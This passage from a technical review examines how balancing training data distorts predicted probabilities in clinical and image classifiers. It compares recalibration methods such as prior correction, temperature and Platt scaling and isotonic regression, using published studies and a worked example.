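Predictions of rare classes can still be overconfident when those classes are more common in the training data than in the test data, as with the medical model retrained on balanced data. Very small classes may also cause overconfidence if a network memorizes, say, five images and then recognizes their accidental features in other images. Testing this would require correcting for the prior first and then grouping the predictions by predicted class.

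Li and colleagues instead fit separate calibration parameters for each predicted class to estimate a network's accuracy on new, unlabeled images. Across three classification tasks and several calibration methods, separate parameters reduced the average error of these estimates from 6.6 to 5.8 percentage points. When the test images came only from the two rarest classes of CIFAR-10, the error fell from 27.0 to 21.7 points. The error remained large because how often predictions of a class are correct depends on the class prior, so parameters fitted on balanced data no longer apply.

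## Results in clinical and tabular prediction

Hospitals usually test a model on patients with the natural class prior, and doctors act on its probabilities. The training data already have the same class prior as the test data, unlike in long-tailed image benchmarks, so balancing the training data creates a mismatch. Many developers balance them anyway, hoping the model will recognize the rare class better.

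### Logistic regression on balanced data

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested this hope in 24 simulated scenarios, with 2,000 training sets in each. The scenarios combined two training set sizes (2,500 or 5,000 patients), four predictor counts (from 3 to 24) and three base rates (30%, 10% and 1%). For each training set, they fitted logistic regressions to the original data and to data balanced by undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE. They then tested the models on 100,000 new cases.

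The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measured how well each model ranked patients. It is the chance that a random ill patient gets a higher predicted risk than a random healthy one. Recalibration that keeps predictions in the same order leaves the AUROC unchanged, so a change in AUROC suggests a change in refinement.

Balancing did not raise the median AUROC in any scenario, and undersampling often lowered it. The calibration intercept, which is negative when predicted risks are too high on average, stayed between −0.05 and 0.03 for models trained on the original data. After balancing, its median was −4.5 or lower at a base rate of 1%, −2.1 or lower at 10%, and −0.7 or lower at 30%. The change in class prior alone would give intercepts of −4.60, −2.20 and −0.85, so it accounts for nearly all of the error.

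The ovarian tumour data described earlier, in which about 20% of tumours were malignant, showed the same pattern. The AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 for every model, but the intercept moved from about 0.06 to between −1.32 (SMOTE) and −1.50 (undersampling). The models also classified the 674 test patients very differently at a threshold of 50%:

| Model and threshold | Malignant tumours found | Benign tumours correctly classified |
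|---|---|---|
| Original data, threshold 50% | 31% | 96% |
| Original data, threshold 19.2%, or balanced data, threshold 50% | 69–75% | 74–78% |

The 19.2% threshold equals the share of malignant tumours in the training data. Lowering the threshold to this value had about the same effect on classification as balancing, without changing the predicted probabilities.

These rates imply that balancing reduced accuracy from 82–83% to 73–77%, below the 79% from calling every tumour benign. Balanced accuracy rose from about 64% to more than 70%. The balanced training data is therefore better by balanced accuracy, but the original data is better by both accuracy and calibration.

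The inflated risks would also lead to unnecessary referrals. Suppose doctors want to refer patients whose risk of malignancy exceeds 30%. Because balancing changes the prior, a predicted risk of 30% here corresponds to a true risk of about 9%. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues calculated net benefit, which subtracts a penalty for unnecessary treatment from the number of patients correctly treated. The balanced models had a negative net benefit at thresholds of 30% and above, so referring nobody would have been better.

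### Machine-learning models

Models more flexible than logistic regression might benefit more from balancing. In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) compared six algorithms in 18 simulated scenarios, again with 2,000 datasets each. Four were logistic regression, support vector machines, random forests and XGBoost, a form of boosted decision trees. The other two, RUSBoost and EasyEnsemble, undersample the data internally. They trained each algorithm on the original data and on four balanced versions of it, which gave 30 models per dataset.

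In a typical scenario with a base rate of 20%, the four ordinary algorithms each had a median Brier score of 0.12 on the original data. After undersampling, the score was about 0.20 for every algorithm except the support vector machine, which scored 0.16. A forecast of 20% for every patient would also have scored 0.16, so most of the models had worse Brier scores than this constant forecast after undersampling, although they still ranked patients well.

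At a base rate of 2%, the ordinary algorithms scored 0.02 on the original data and 0.17 to 0.22 after undersampling. The constant forecast also scores 0.02 at this base rate, so scores rounded to two decimal places can't show whether the original models had any skill.

Random forests trained on oversampled data were an exception, as they stayed well calibrated at a base rate of 20%. Carriero and colleagues left the reason to future research. This is likely because copies of a patient always end up in the same leaf of a decision tree as the original. If the leaf contains only one class, extra copies do not change its prediction. This would be similar to how a neural network that fits its training data perfectly hardly responds to class weights.

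The exception did not hold in their data from 34,098 intensive-care patients, 17% of whom died within 90 days. Every model trained with a correction for imbalance, including the random forest with oversampling, overestimated their risk of death.

### Ten published clinical tasks

*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) retrained models for ten clinical tasks, changing only the class shares of the training data. The datasets cover 605,842 patients, and the rarer outcome makes up between 1.9% and 34.9% of cases. Balancing lowered the AUROC by a median of 0.002 with oversampling, 0.004 with undersampling and 0.010 with SMOTE. The median Brier score rose by between 0.029 and 0.080, depending on the method.

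The table compares four of their models. The expected intercept is what the change in class prior would produce in a calibrated model.

| Task and model | Expected intercept | Intercept, undersampling | Brier, original data | Brier, oversampling | Brier, undersampling | Brier, SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | −2.08 | −2.12 | 0.089 | 0.201 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
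| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | −1.82 | −1.83 | 0.098 | 0.173 | 0.183 | 0.160 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | −3.18 | −3.42 | 0.027 | 0.162 | 0.184 | 0.043 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, AutoGluon | −3.18 | −3.51 | 0.027 | 0.029 | 0.183 | 0.031 |

Undersampling shifted the intercept by about the expected amount in all four models. Oversampling did the same for XGBoost, whose intercept was −3.27. But AutoGluon, which combines several kinds of model, had an intercept of only −1.36 when trained on the same oversampled data. Developers therefore cannot assume that a flexible model fully reflects the class proportions of its training set.

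The Brier score can also change little when calibration or discrimination gets much worse. With oversampling, AutoGluon's Brier score rose by only 0.002, but its calibration slope fell from 0.98 to 0.62, which means its predictions became too extreme. With SMOTE, its Brier score rose by 0.004, but its AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.73.

In a sepsis task, balancing produced an intercept of +2.5 instead of a negative one. The outcome appears to be survival, which was the common class, so balancing made the predicted chance of survival too low. The expected intercept is also +2.5.

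The study's result for the logistic regression predicting cardiovascular death looks wrong. The model has an intercept of −3.30 and a Brier score of 0.201 on the "original" data, where a base-rate forecast would score about 0.03. It was probably already trained on balanced or weighted data. If so, including it makes the average harm from balancing look smaller than it was.

### Undersampling in tree ensembles

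In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) reports a clear reversal between a classification score and a calibration score. Liu used random forests and boosted trees on five public datasets with imbalance ratios from 1.9 to 70. The classification score was F1, the harmonic mean of recall (the share of positive cases found) and precision (the share of positive predictions that are right). The table gives averages over the datasets, both models and ten random seeds.

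| Training method | F1 | AUROC | Binned ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.530 | 0.850 | 0.052 | 0.111 |
| Class weights | 0.533 | 0.861 | 0.058 | 0.113 |
| Oversampling | 0.545 | 0.863 | 0.064 | 0.114 |
| SMOTE | 0.546 | 0.867 | 0.061 | 0.114 |
| Undersampling | 0.555 | 0.839 | 0.186 | 0.177 |

Undersampling has the best F1 and the worst value on the other three measures. F1 depends on the decision threshold, which balancing moves. Since the AUROC fell, the higher F1 is not evidence that undersampling helped the models separate the classes.

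More than half of the average increase in ECE comes from one dataset, which has 34 positive cases among 2,417. Undersampling left about 54 training cases in each round of cross-validation, and the ECE rose from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes the rise mainly to the tiny training set. A control random forest trained on a balanced random sample of about 50 cases had nearly the same ECE, 0.397.

But the control has the same class shares as the undersampled data, so it cannot separate the effect of sample size from the effect of the changed prior. A sample of 54 cases with the natural prior would contain no positive cases nearly half the time. A forest trained on a sample with no positive cases would be useless because it would predict a risk of zero for everyone, but its ECE would be only 0.014.

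The changed prior explains the inflated risks better than the small sample does. If the predictions were too high in every bin, an ECE of 0.395 means they averaged about 41%. Prior correction would turn a prediction of 41% into 1.0%, close to the true rate of 1.4%. The small sample probably contributed too, because it gave the forest little information, and a model that learned nothing from balanced data would predict about 50% for everyone. On a larger dataset, where undersampling left about 3,000 training cases, the ECE still rose from 0.022 to 0.123.

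### Why studies of SMOTE favour it

Researchers who propose resampling methods usually don't measure calibration. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, examined 71 empirical studies of SMOTE and related methods and found that none measured it. They searched the full texts for Brier scores, calibration errors and reliability diagrams. One study used the Brier score, but only inside its algorithm, to judge how hard a case was to classify. AI agents did much of the coding of the studies, and a blind second coding of 15 studies also found no calibration measure. Only 2 of the 110 applications of SMOTE that they examined in full text assessed calibration.

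The most common score in the 71 studies was the G-mean, the square root of recall multiplied by specificity (the share of negative cases classified correctly). Balancing the training data raises recall and lowers specificity, which usually raises the G-mean. In their own benchmark, Intharah and colleagues compared SMOTE with no resampling 636 times, using six algorithms on each of 106 datasets. SMOTE did better in 83.5% of the comparisons by G-mean, 61.8% by F1 and 49.7% by AUROC, but it made the Brier score worse in 74%.

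With random forests and boosted trees, choosing a better threshold on the original data gave a higher G-mean than SMOTE, by a median of about 0.04. SMOTE made TabPFN-3.5, a model pretrained on synthetic tables, slightly worse. Over 38 tasks, its AUROC fell by a median of 0.017 and its Brier score rose by 0.012.

Distorted probabilities do not directly matter to someone who needs only labels. For them, balancing can be a workable way to lower the decision threshold, especially in software that does not let users change it. But balancing sets the threshold at the base rate, whatever the costs of false positives and false negatives. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues add that doctors and patients may weigh these costs differently. Each can apply their own threshold to a calibrated probability, but not to a label.

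A model trained with a correction for class imbalance can still produce useful probabilities. Miguel-Medina, Góngora Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application*, used class weights to train boosted trees on 325 heart-surgery patients, 8% of whom died within 30 days. The model's accuracy was 91.7%, slightly below the 92% from predicting that everyone survives, but its NLL was 0.210, better than the 0.279 from a base-rate forecast. These figures are uncertain because there were so few deaths, and the paper reports 26 deaths but includes only 16 in its table of correct and incorrect predictions.

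### Evidence that resampling improves ranking

A higher AUROC would be a stronger argument for resampling, because moving the threshold does not change AUROC. Welvaars, Oosterhoff and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance problem (IRCIP)*, report large gains from resampling in predicting which of 7,570 urology patients would return to hospital within 30 days. About 10% did. The AUROC of a random forest rose from 0.82 to 0.93 with SMOTE, and to 0.96 with ADASYN, a related method that creates more synthetic cases where the classes are hard to separate. A neural network's rose from 0.74 to 0.93 with either method.

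These gains probably come from how the researchers tested the models. They did not resample the original test set, but they also describe scoring the models by cross-validation on each resampled dataset. The held-out parts would then contain synthetic patients who closely resemble patients in the training parts. Undersampling, which creates no synthetic patients, raised the random forest's AUROC only from 0.82 to 0.83.

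The reported precision also suggests that the test data were balanced. After undersampling, logistic regression had a recall of 66% and a precision of 70%. If 10% of patients returned, these figures would require a false alarm rate of only 3%, which normally implies an AUROC of at least 0.81, but the reported AUROC is 0.77. With equal class sizes, the false alarm rate would be 28%, which is consistent with the reported AUROC. If the test data were balanced, the paper's Brier scores are not comparable either, because the base-rate forecast scores 0.09 on the original data and 0.25 on balanced data.

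Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of applications of SMOTE mistakenly resample the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test data. They found eight studies that compared this with resampling only the training data, and in all eight, resampling before the split inflated the results.

More careful studies have found smaller gains for some algorithms. Carriero and colleagues found that, at a base rate of 2%, every balancing method improved the AUROC of support vector machines and random forests, but balancing made XGBoost worse. Intharah and colleagues describe a 2019 benchmark by Kovács on 104 datasets, in which SMOTE raised the average AUROC from 0.857 to 0.900 for support vector machines and from 0.812 to 0.881 for single decision trees. That benchmark did not include strong ensembles such as boosted trees. In Intharah and colleagues' own benchmark, SMOTE did not significantly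 change the AUROC of random forests or boosted trees.

Undersampling may improve ranking partly by compensating for a poorly tuned model. Andersen and colleagues found one case in which it clearly improved ranking. The AUROC of a random forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care rose from 0.88 to 0.91. The original forest had a calibration slope of only 0.11, so its predictions were far too extreme, and undersampling raised the slope to 0.56. But undersampling also inflated the predicted risks, and the Brier score rose from 0.016 to 0.118. Larger leaves in the trees might have had a similar benefit without inflating the risks.

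### When recalibration repairs the probabilities

If resampling improves ranking, developers can try to keep that gain and correct the probabilities afterwards. The simplest way to do this after random resampling is prior correction. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance* proposes it for models trained on artificially balanced data, and reports very poor calibration without it, both in simulations and in data from a large stroke trial.

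Van den Goorbergh and colleagues instead estimated the shift by fitting a new intercept on the original training data. This brought the median calibration intercept to between −0.07 and 0.03, with one exception. At a base rate of 1%, undersampling 2,500 patients left about 25 ill and 25 healthy patients. An ordinary logistic regression with 24 predictors could often separate such small groups perfectly, which made its coefficients grow without limit, and a new intercept could not repair the model. Penalizing large coefficients prevented this failure.

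Carriero and colleagues conclude that recalibration often failed to restore calibration, but they fitted only an intercept, which cannot change the calibration slope. Oversampling and SMOTE had made many of the models' predictions too extreme, and correcting that requires fitting a slope as well. Their result therefore shows the limits of intercept-only recalibration and leaves open whether Platt scaling, which fits both an intercept and a slope, would have worked.

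Liu tested Platt scaling on models trained with SMOTE. It reduced their average ECE from 0.061 to 0.021, compared with 0.052 for models trained on the original data. But Liu did not apply Platt scaling to those original-data models, so the comparison does not show that SMOTE followed by Platt scaling is better than Platt scaling alone. Platt scaling also required holding back 30% of the training data. The AUROC fell from 0.867 to 0.848, which cancelled the gain from SMOTE, and F1 fell to 0.511, below the 0.530 of the original-data models. Liu also recommends Platt scaling after undersampling but did not test that combination.

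Prior correction did not improve the calibration of boosted trees trained with SMOTE. Their ECE rose from 0.090 to 0.096 on average, and from 0.035 to 0.082 on an income dataset. Liu attributes this to the distortion that SMOTE causes within the rare class, which prior correction cannot remove.

Another possible reason is that the trees' predictions had never fully shifted to the balanced prior, so dividing the odds by the full imbalance ratio made the risks too low. SMOTE had raised the trees' average ECE by less than 0.01. On the income data, averaged over both kinds of model, the ECE was 0.024 with SMOTE and 0.123 with undersampling. Applying the same correction after random oversampling, which leaves the distribution within each class unchanged, would help separate the two explanations. If the correction failed there too, SMOTE's synthetic cases could not be the whole cause.

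A fair test of resampling would recalibrate both the model trained on balanced data and the one trained on the original data. Carriero and colleagues did this, but adjusted only the intercept, and the large differences in Brier score nearly disappeared. Training on balanced data gave better calibration than training on the original data in only a few cases, all with random forests or support vector machines.

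## Comparing classifiers after recalibration

Recalibrating the models on the same held-out data before comparing them shows how much of the difference in their NLL comes from miscalibration. The result depends on which errors the recalibration method can correct.

### What the common methods fit

| Method | What it fits | Parameters for $K$ classes | Can it change the top class? |
|---|---|---|---|
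| Temperature scaling | One number that divides every logit | 1 | No |
| Platt scaling (two classes) | A slope and an intercept for the logit | 2 | Yes, by moving a prediction across 50% |
| Isotonic regression (two classes) | A step function that never decreases | As many steps as the data support | Yes, and it can create ties |
| Vector scaling | A slope and an offset for each class's logit | $2K$ | Yes |
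| Matrix scaling | A $K\times K$ matrix applied to the logits, plus $K$ offsets | $K(K+1)$ | Yes |

Isotonic regression minimizes squared error on the held-out data, and the other methods minimize NLL. To fit it, software sorts the cases by prediction and averages neighbouring outcomes wherever they decrease. If five patients have outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, in order of predicted risk, their new risks are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. This merges different predictions, which can raise the refinement error. It also produces probabilities of exactly 0 and 1, which give an infinite log loss if they are wrong. Rare classes make zeros likely, because long runs of low predictions may contain no positive case. With more than two classes, analysts usually apply isotonic regression to each class against the rest and rescale the results to sum to 1.

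In large samples, fitting $d$ parameters to $n$ cases adds about $d/(2n)$ to the expected NLL. With 100 classes and 5,000 held-out images, the increase is about 0.0001 for temperature scaling and 0.02 for vector scaling. Matrix scaling has 10,100 parameters, too many for the formula to be reliable. When Guo and colleagues applied matrix scaling to a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, its ECE rose from 16.5% to 25.5%, while temperature scaling reduced it to 1.3%. They also found that vector scaling learned nearly the same slope for every class, and concluded that a network's miscalibration is simple enough for one number to correct. But they assumed that the training, validation and test data all came from the same distribution, so their result does not cover a change of class prior.

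### Temperatures, offsets and rare classes

Temperature scaling cannot undo a change of prior, because the change adds a constant to each class's logit and a temperature only multiplies the logits. For the earlier two-group model retrained on balanced data, the best temperature is 0.82, which changes the predicted risks from 89.6% and 18.1% to 93.2% and 13.7%. This lowers the NLL only from 0.391 to 0.384, whereas prior correction lowers it to 0.042. The high-risk group's prediction moves further from the true risk of 8%, because lowering the other group's prediction reduces the NLL by more than raising this one increases it.

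Vector scaling can reproduce prior correction exactly, with slopes of 1 and the right offsets, but those offsets are hard to estimate for tail classes. At the best fit, the predicted probabilities of class $k$ add up to $n_k$, the number of held-out cases from that class. The statistical information about the offset is the sum of $p_k(1-p_k)$ over all held-out cases, which cannot exceed $n_k$, so the offset's standard error is at least $1/\sqrt{n_k}$. A 95% interval for the correction to the odds therefore extends by a factor of at least 1.2 in each direction when the class has 100 held-out cases, and at least 2.4 when it has five.

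A class may also have no held-out cases. If developers hold out a random 10% of the 100-class long-tailed dataset, there is a 59% chance that they include none of the smallest class's five images. The held-out NLL then keeps improving as that class's offset falls towards minus infinity, and the recalibrated network never predicts the class.

Prior correction avoids this problem because it takes the offsets from known class shares instead of estimating them. A compromise is to fit two numbers, a temperature $T$ and a strength $\lambda$, and use the logits

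$$\frac{z_k}{T} + \lambda\ln\frac{\pi'_k}{\pi_k}$$

where $z_k$ is the original logit, $\pi_k$ the training prior and $\pi'_k$ the new one. Full prior correction has $\lambda = 1$. A smaller value suits a network that has only partly absorbed the training prior, and the number of parameters stays at two however many classes there are.

### A comparison procedure

To find out why accuracy and NLL rank two models differently, an analyst can take these steps:

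1. Choose the class prior of the population where the model will be used. If the test set has a different one, average the losses and accuracies within each class and weight the averages by the chosen prior.
2. Correct each model's probabilities from its own training prior to the chosen one.
3. Recalibrate every model with the same method, on the same held-out cases.
4. On separate test cases, compare NLL before and after these adjustments, together with accuracy.

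The held-out cases should also have the chosen prior, or be weighted by class to match it. If they have the training prior instead, recalibrating first and correcting the prior afterwards is simpler.

If recalibration removes a gap in NLL, the gap was due to miscalibration. In the earlier examples, recalibration would remove M's deficit against N but not R's deficit against S. A gap that remains is due to either a difference in refinement error or miscalibration that the method could not fit. Repeating the comparison with a more flexible method, such as a smooth curve, helps separate these causes. If the gap changes by more than the extra parameters would explain, part of it was due to miscalibration.

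### A worked example

In this invented example, 1,000 of 10,000 test patients are ill, and this 10% base rate is the one that matters. Developers trained model D on data in which ill patients were repeated until they made up 25% of the cases. Model D is also overconfident and doubles every log-odds. Model G was trained on the natural data and is calibrated.

| Model and risk group | Patients | Ill | Share ill | Predicted risk |
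|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, high | 800 | 600 | 75% | 98.8% |
| D, middle | 1,200 | 240 | 20% | 36.0% |
| D, low | 8,000 | 160 | 2% | 0.37% |
| G, high | 600 | 420 | 70% | 70% |
| G, middle | 1,400 | 350 | 25% | 25% |
| G, low | 8,000 | 230 | 2.9% | 2.9% |

D has the better accuracy, but G has the better NLL until D is recalibrated:

| | Accuracy, D | Accuracy, G | NLL, D | NLL, G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
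| Raw predictions | 94.0% | 92.4% | 0.249 | 0.220 |
| After prior correction | 94.0% | 92.4% | 0.238 | 0.220 |
| After Platt scaling as well | 94.0% | 92.4% | 0.183 | 0.220 |

Prior correction divides D's odds by 3, which removes only a sixth of its calibration error. Platt scaling, fitted on a large held-out set, then gives a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of −0.55. The intercept is needed because D had doubled the log-odds, including the training prior's contribution, which one prior correction did not fully remove. Temperature scaling alone would have reduced the NLL to 0.189.

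D's deficit of 0.029 before recalibration was therefore due to miscalibration. D separates ill patients from healthy ones better than G does, and after recalibration it leads on both scores.

To check whether chance could explain these gaps, the analyst can resample the test cases within each class. Each round draws 1,000 ill patients and 9,000 healthy ones with replacement, keeps both models' predictions for each patient together, and recomputes the gap. Sampling within classes keeps the base rate at 10% in every round. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the gaps give an interval. If the two models' errors are independent within each class, the intervals are approximately:

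| Gap | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| G's lead in raw NLL | 0.029 | 0.010 to 0.048 |
| D's lead in recalibrated NLL | 0.036 | 0.024 to 0.048 |
| D's lead in accuracy | 1.6 points | 1.0 to 2.2 points |

With 1,000 test patients instead of 10,000, the interval for D's lead in recalibrated NLL would run from −0.003 to 0.075, so the result would be inconclusive. The ill patients are a tenth of the test set but contribute 83% of the variance of this lead. Doubling the number of ill patients would reduce the lead's standard error by 23%, while doubling the number of healthy patients would reduce it by only 4%. For a tail class with five test images, even the interval is unreliable, because resampling can only repeat the same five losses.

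These intervals treat the recalibration as fixed. Fitting Platt scaling to 2,000 cases adds about 0.0005 to the expected NLL, which is negligible here. If the recalibration had hundreds of parameters, the increase could exceed the gap between the classifiers.

### Testing recalibration methods on a large scale

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) compared dozens of recalibration methods in *CalArena*. They report nearly 2,000 experiments; the counts in their table add up to 1,791. In each experiment, they took one model's predictions on one dataset, fitted the recalibration methods on held-out cases and scored them on test cases. The data were images in 41 experiments and tabular in the rest.

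Berta and colleagues score a recalibration method by its post-hoc improvement, the loss before recalibration minus the loss after. In the worked example, this is 0.065 for model D under log loss. Recalibration cannot lower the refinement error, so a positive improvement must come from a lower calibration error. If the method also discards information, the improvement shrinks or becomes negative. ECE does not penalise this loss of information and, as explained earlier, its binned version favours methods that merge predictions. Berta and colleagues add that smooth estimators of calibration error might favour smooth methods.

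For two classes, the best methods on average were quadratic scaling (which adds a squared term to Platt scaling), Platt scaling on the logits, and beta calibration. For more than two classes, structured matrix scaling came first. It has as many parameters as ordinary matrix scaling, but it penalizes them according to the numbers of cases and classes. Ordinary matrix scaling barely beat temperature scaling overall, and on the image datasets it raised the log loss by 7.6 on average.

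The next table gives the average improvement from recalibration over 832 two-class experiments with older kinds of tabular model. Negative numbers mean that the score got worse.

| Method | ECE, percentage points | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic scaling | 0.92 | 0.0036 | 0.013 |
| Platt scaling on logits | 0.75 | 0.0030 | 0.011 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.67 | 0.0024 | 0.013 |
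| Isotonic regression | 1.81 | 0.0023 | −0.162 |
| Histogram binning, equal width | 2.13 | 0.0008 | −0.104 |
| Histogram binning, equal count | 2.44 | −0.0044 | −0.125 |

Equal-count binning had the best ECE but the worst Brier score. The confidence intervals are wide, about ±0.004 for most of the Brier scores, because results vary widely between datasets. Berta and colleagues therefore rank methods by how often they beat the others on the same experiment. On these data, the leading methods won only about 60% of the comparisons, while leaving the predictions unchanged won about 50%, so there was little to gain from recalibration. The gains were much larger on images, where the original networks were badly calibrated, and even equal-count binning improved the Brier score in the two-class experiments.

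*Accuracy, Log-Likelihood and Calibration under Class Imbalance* prefers the Brier score to log loss because log loss can be infinite. For rare classes, this choice hides an important fault in isotonic regression. Its Brier score is about as good as that of temperature scaling, but its log loss is much worse, probably because it assigns zero probability to events that then happen.

The benchmark gives no results by class balance and does not test a change of class prior between fitting and testing. Its most relevant result for rare classes comes from ImageNet, where applying equal-count binning to each of the 1,000 classes separately lowered accuracy by 74 percentage points, although it improved ECE by 2.8 points. Each class makes up about 0.1% of the images, so at most about 1% of the images in the top tenth of predictions for a class can belong to it. All the images in that bin get the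 same low probability, including those the network had recognized with near certainty. A binary problem with a base rate of 0.1% would lose information in the same way.

Berta and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They ran every method with fixed settings and included few image datasets and no language models. They also judged the whole probability vector, so a method that is best for top-label calibration might rank lower.

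### Whether minimizing NLL can worsen calibration

*Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2026) argues that NLL is the wrong objective for recalibration. Guo, Tao and colleagues used a small neural network to choose a separate temperature for each image, using only the gap between the two largest logits. When they trained the network to minimize NLL on ImageNet, NLL fell by 15% between epochs 30 and 80, but ECE rose by 8% of its value. They therefore trained it on a smoothed version of ECE instead, a method they call SMART.

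If the recalibration function is unrestricted, replacing each prediction with the true frequency minimizes both objectives, so they cannot conflict at the optimum. A restricted function can't match every true frequency, so the best fit depends on which objective we minimize. Suppose a classifier predicts a risk of 80% for a fifth of patients, of whom 95% are ill, and 70% for the rest, of whom 67% are ill.

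| Recalibration | New predictions | NLL | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80%, 70% | 0.568 | 0.054 |
| Temperature with the lowest NLL | 82.5%, 72.1% | 0.566 | 0.066 |
| Temperature with the lowest calibration error | 76.1%, 67% | 0.574 | 0.038 |
| Platt scaling | 95%, 67% | 0.547 | 0 |

The temperature that minimizes NLL increases the calibration error, and the temperature that minimizes calibration error increases the NLL. Estimation cannot be the cause, because the calibration error here is exact. The two metrics conflict because NLL gives extra weight to the large error in the small group, while calibration error counts every percentage point equally. Platt scaling, which has one more parameter, removes the conflict.

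The proof in the SMART paper concerns a restricted function of this kind. The function changes the temperature by the same factor for all cases within a range of margins, even though some of these cases are underconfident and others are overconfident. Under the proof's conditions, this change lowers the NLL but raises a lower bound on the smooth calibration error. The error itself could still fall, since it may be well above that bound.

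The experiments suggest that restriction is not the whole explanation. These are the ECEs, in percentage points, of one ImageNet network (ViT-B/16) after recalibration with three objectives. Its ECE before recalibration was 5.62.

| Method | Fitted by NLL | Fitted by Brier score | Fitted by smoothed ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One temperature | 3.73 | 3.11 | 3.08 |
| Parameterized temperature scaling | 5.69 | 2.57 | 0.77 |
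| SMART's network | 3.62 | 0.80 | 0.48 |

The choice of objective made little difference when fitting a single temperature, but a large difference when fitting SMART's more flexible network. With SMART, the Brier score, which is proper like NLL, did almost as well as smoothed ECE, so proper scores in general don't explain the difference. With another classifier, ResNet-50, fitting SMART by NLL gave an ECE of 0.93, lower than the 1.38 from the Brier score.

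A likely reason NLL gave poor results is that it depends on all 1,000 probabilities, whereas ECE here uses only the largest. Changing an image's temperature changes all of them, so improving the fit for lower-ranked classes can worsen it for the top one. A fairer test would train the same network to minimize the binary log loss for predicting whether the top class is correct. Minimizing that loss without restrictions would make top-label calibration perfect.

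Estimation error is too small to explain the difference between 3.62 and 0.48. With 15 bins and 40,000 test images, a perfectly calibrated network would have an ECE of roughly half a point by chance. SMART's best results are therefore close to the smallest error this test could detect. But the comparison favours SMART, because SMART minimizes a smoothed version of ECE, which is also used to evaluate it.

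While fitting an extra layer to a trained network, Jung, Seo and colleagues (2023) found two epochs with the same total NLL but different ECEs. They concluded in *Scaling of Class-wise Training Losses for Post-hoc Calibration* that the total loss is irrelevant to calibration error. That conclusion is too strong, because if the layer never mapped different predictions to the same output, the refinement error was the same at both epochs, and so was the calibration part of the NLL. Top-label ECE could still differ because it only measures the calibration of the probability assigned to the predicted class.

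Fitting by ECE can discard useful information, because ECE does not reward keeping it. With two classes, a temperature proportional to the margin would give every case the same confidence. This could make ECE nearly zero, but it would remove the distinction between easy and hard cases. SMART did not collapse in this way, and it greatly improved the NLL of ordinary networks on CIFAR-100. But for a network trained with focal loss, it reduced ECE from 2.14 to 1.12 points while raising NLL from 0.747 to 0.758, so the post-hoc improvement in log loss was negative.

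The SMART paper also reports results on ImageNet-LT, but these do not show the effect of training on imbalanced data because the networks are standard pretrained ones. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-LT is 76.0%, almost the same as its 76.2% on ordinary ImageNet.

An analyst who wants to explain a gap in NLL should recalibrate by minimizing NLL, because this shows how much of the loss recalibration can remove. An analyst who needs only a reliable confidence in the top class has reason to fit that confidence directly.

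### When to compare raw scores

Raw scores are the right comparison when people will use the model's probabilities without adjusting them. A clinic that buys a risk calculator and has no labelled patients of its own cannot recalibrate it, so model G is the better choice for that clinic, even though D contains more information. Raw scores are also appropriate for testing whether a training method produces calibrated probabilities, because recalibration would hide any difference in calibration.

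A recalibration fitted in one hospital may also fail in another. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models for eight tasks and tested them on data from new scanners, places or populations. Methods that improved calibration on the new data often worsened it on the original data. Before recalibration, models trained with both softened labels and a penalty on overconfidence were the best calibrated on new data. These training techniques were unnecessary when the models were recalibrated afterwards. In the chest X-ray and retina tasks, the scanners, patients and disease prevalence all changed together, so the results do not isolate the effect of the class prior.

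A developer who expects such a change should fit the recalibration on the data that will be available in practice, then compare the raw and recalibrated models on cases from the new setting. If the rare class has only a few held-out cases, the raw or prior-corrected probabilities may be better.
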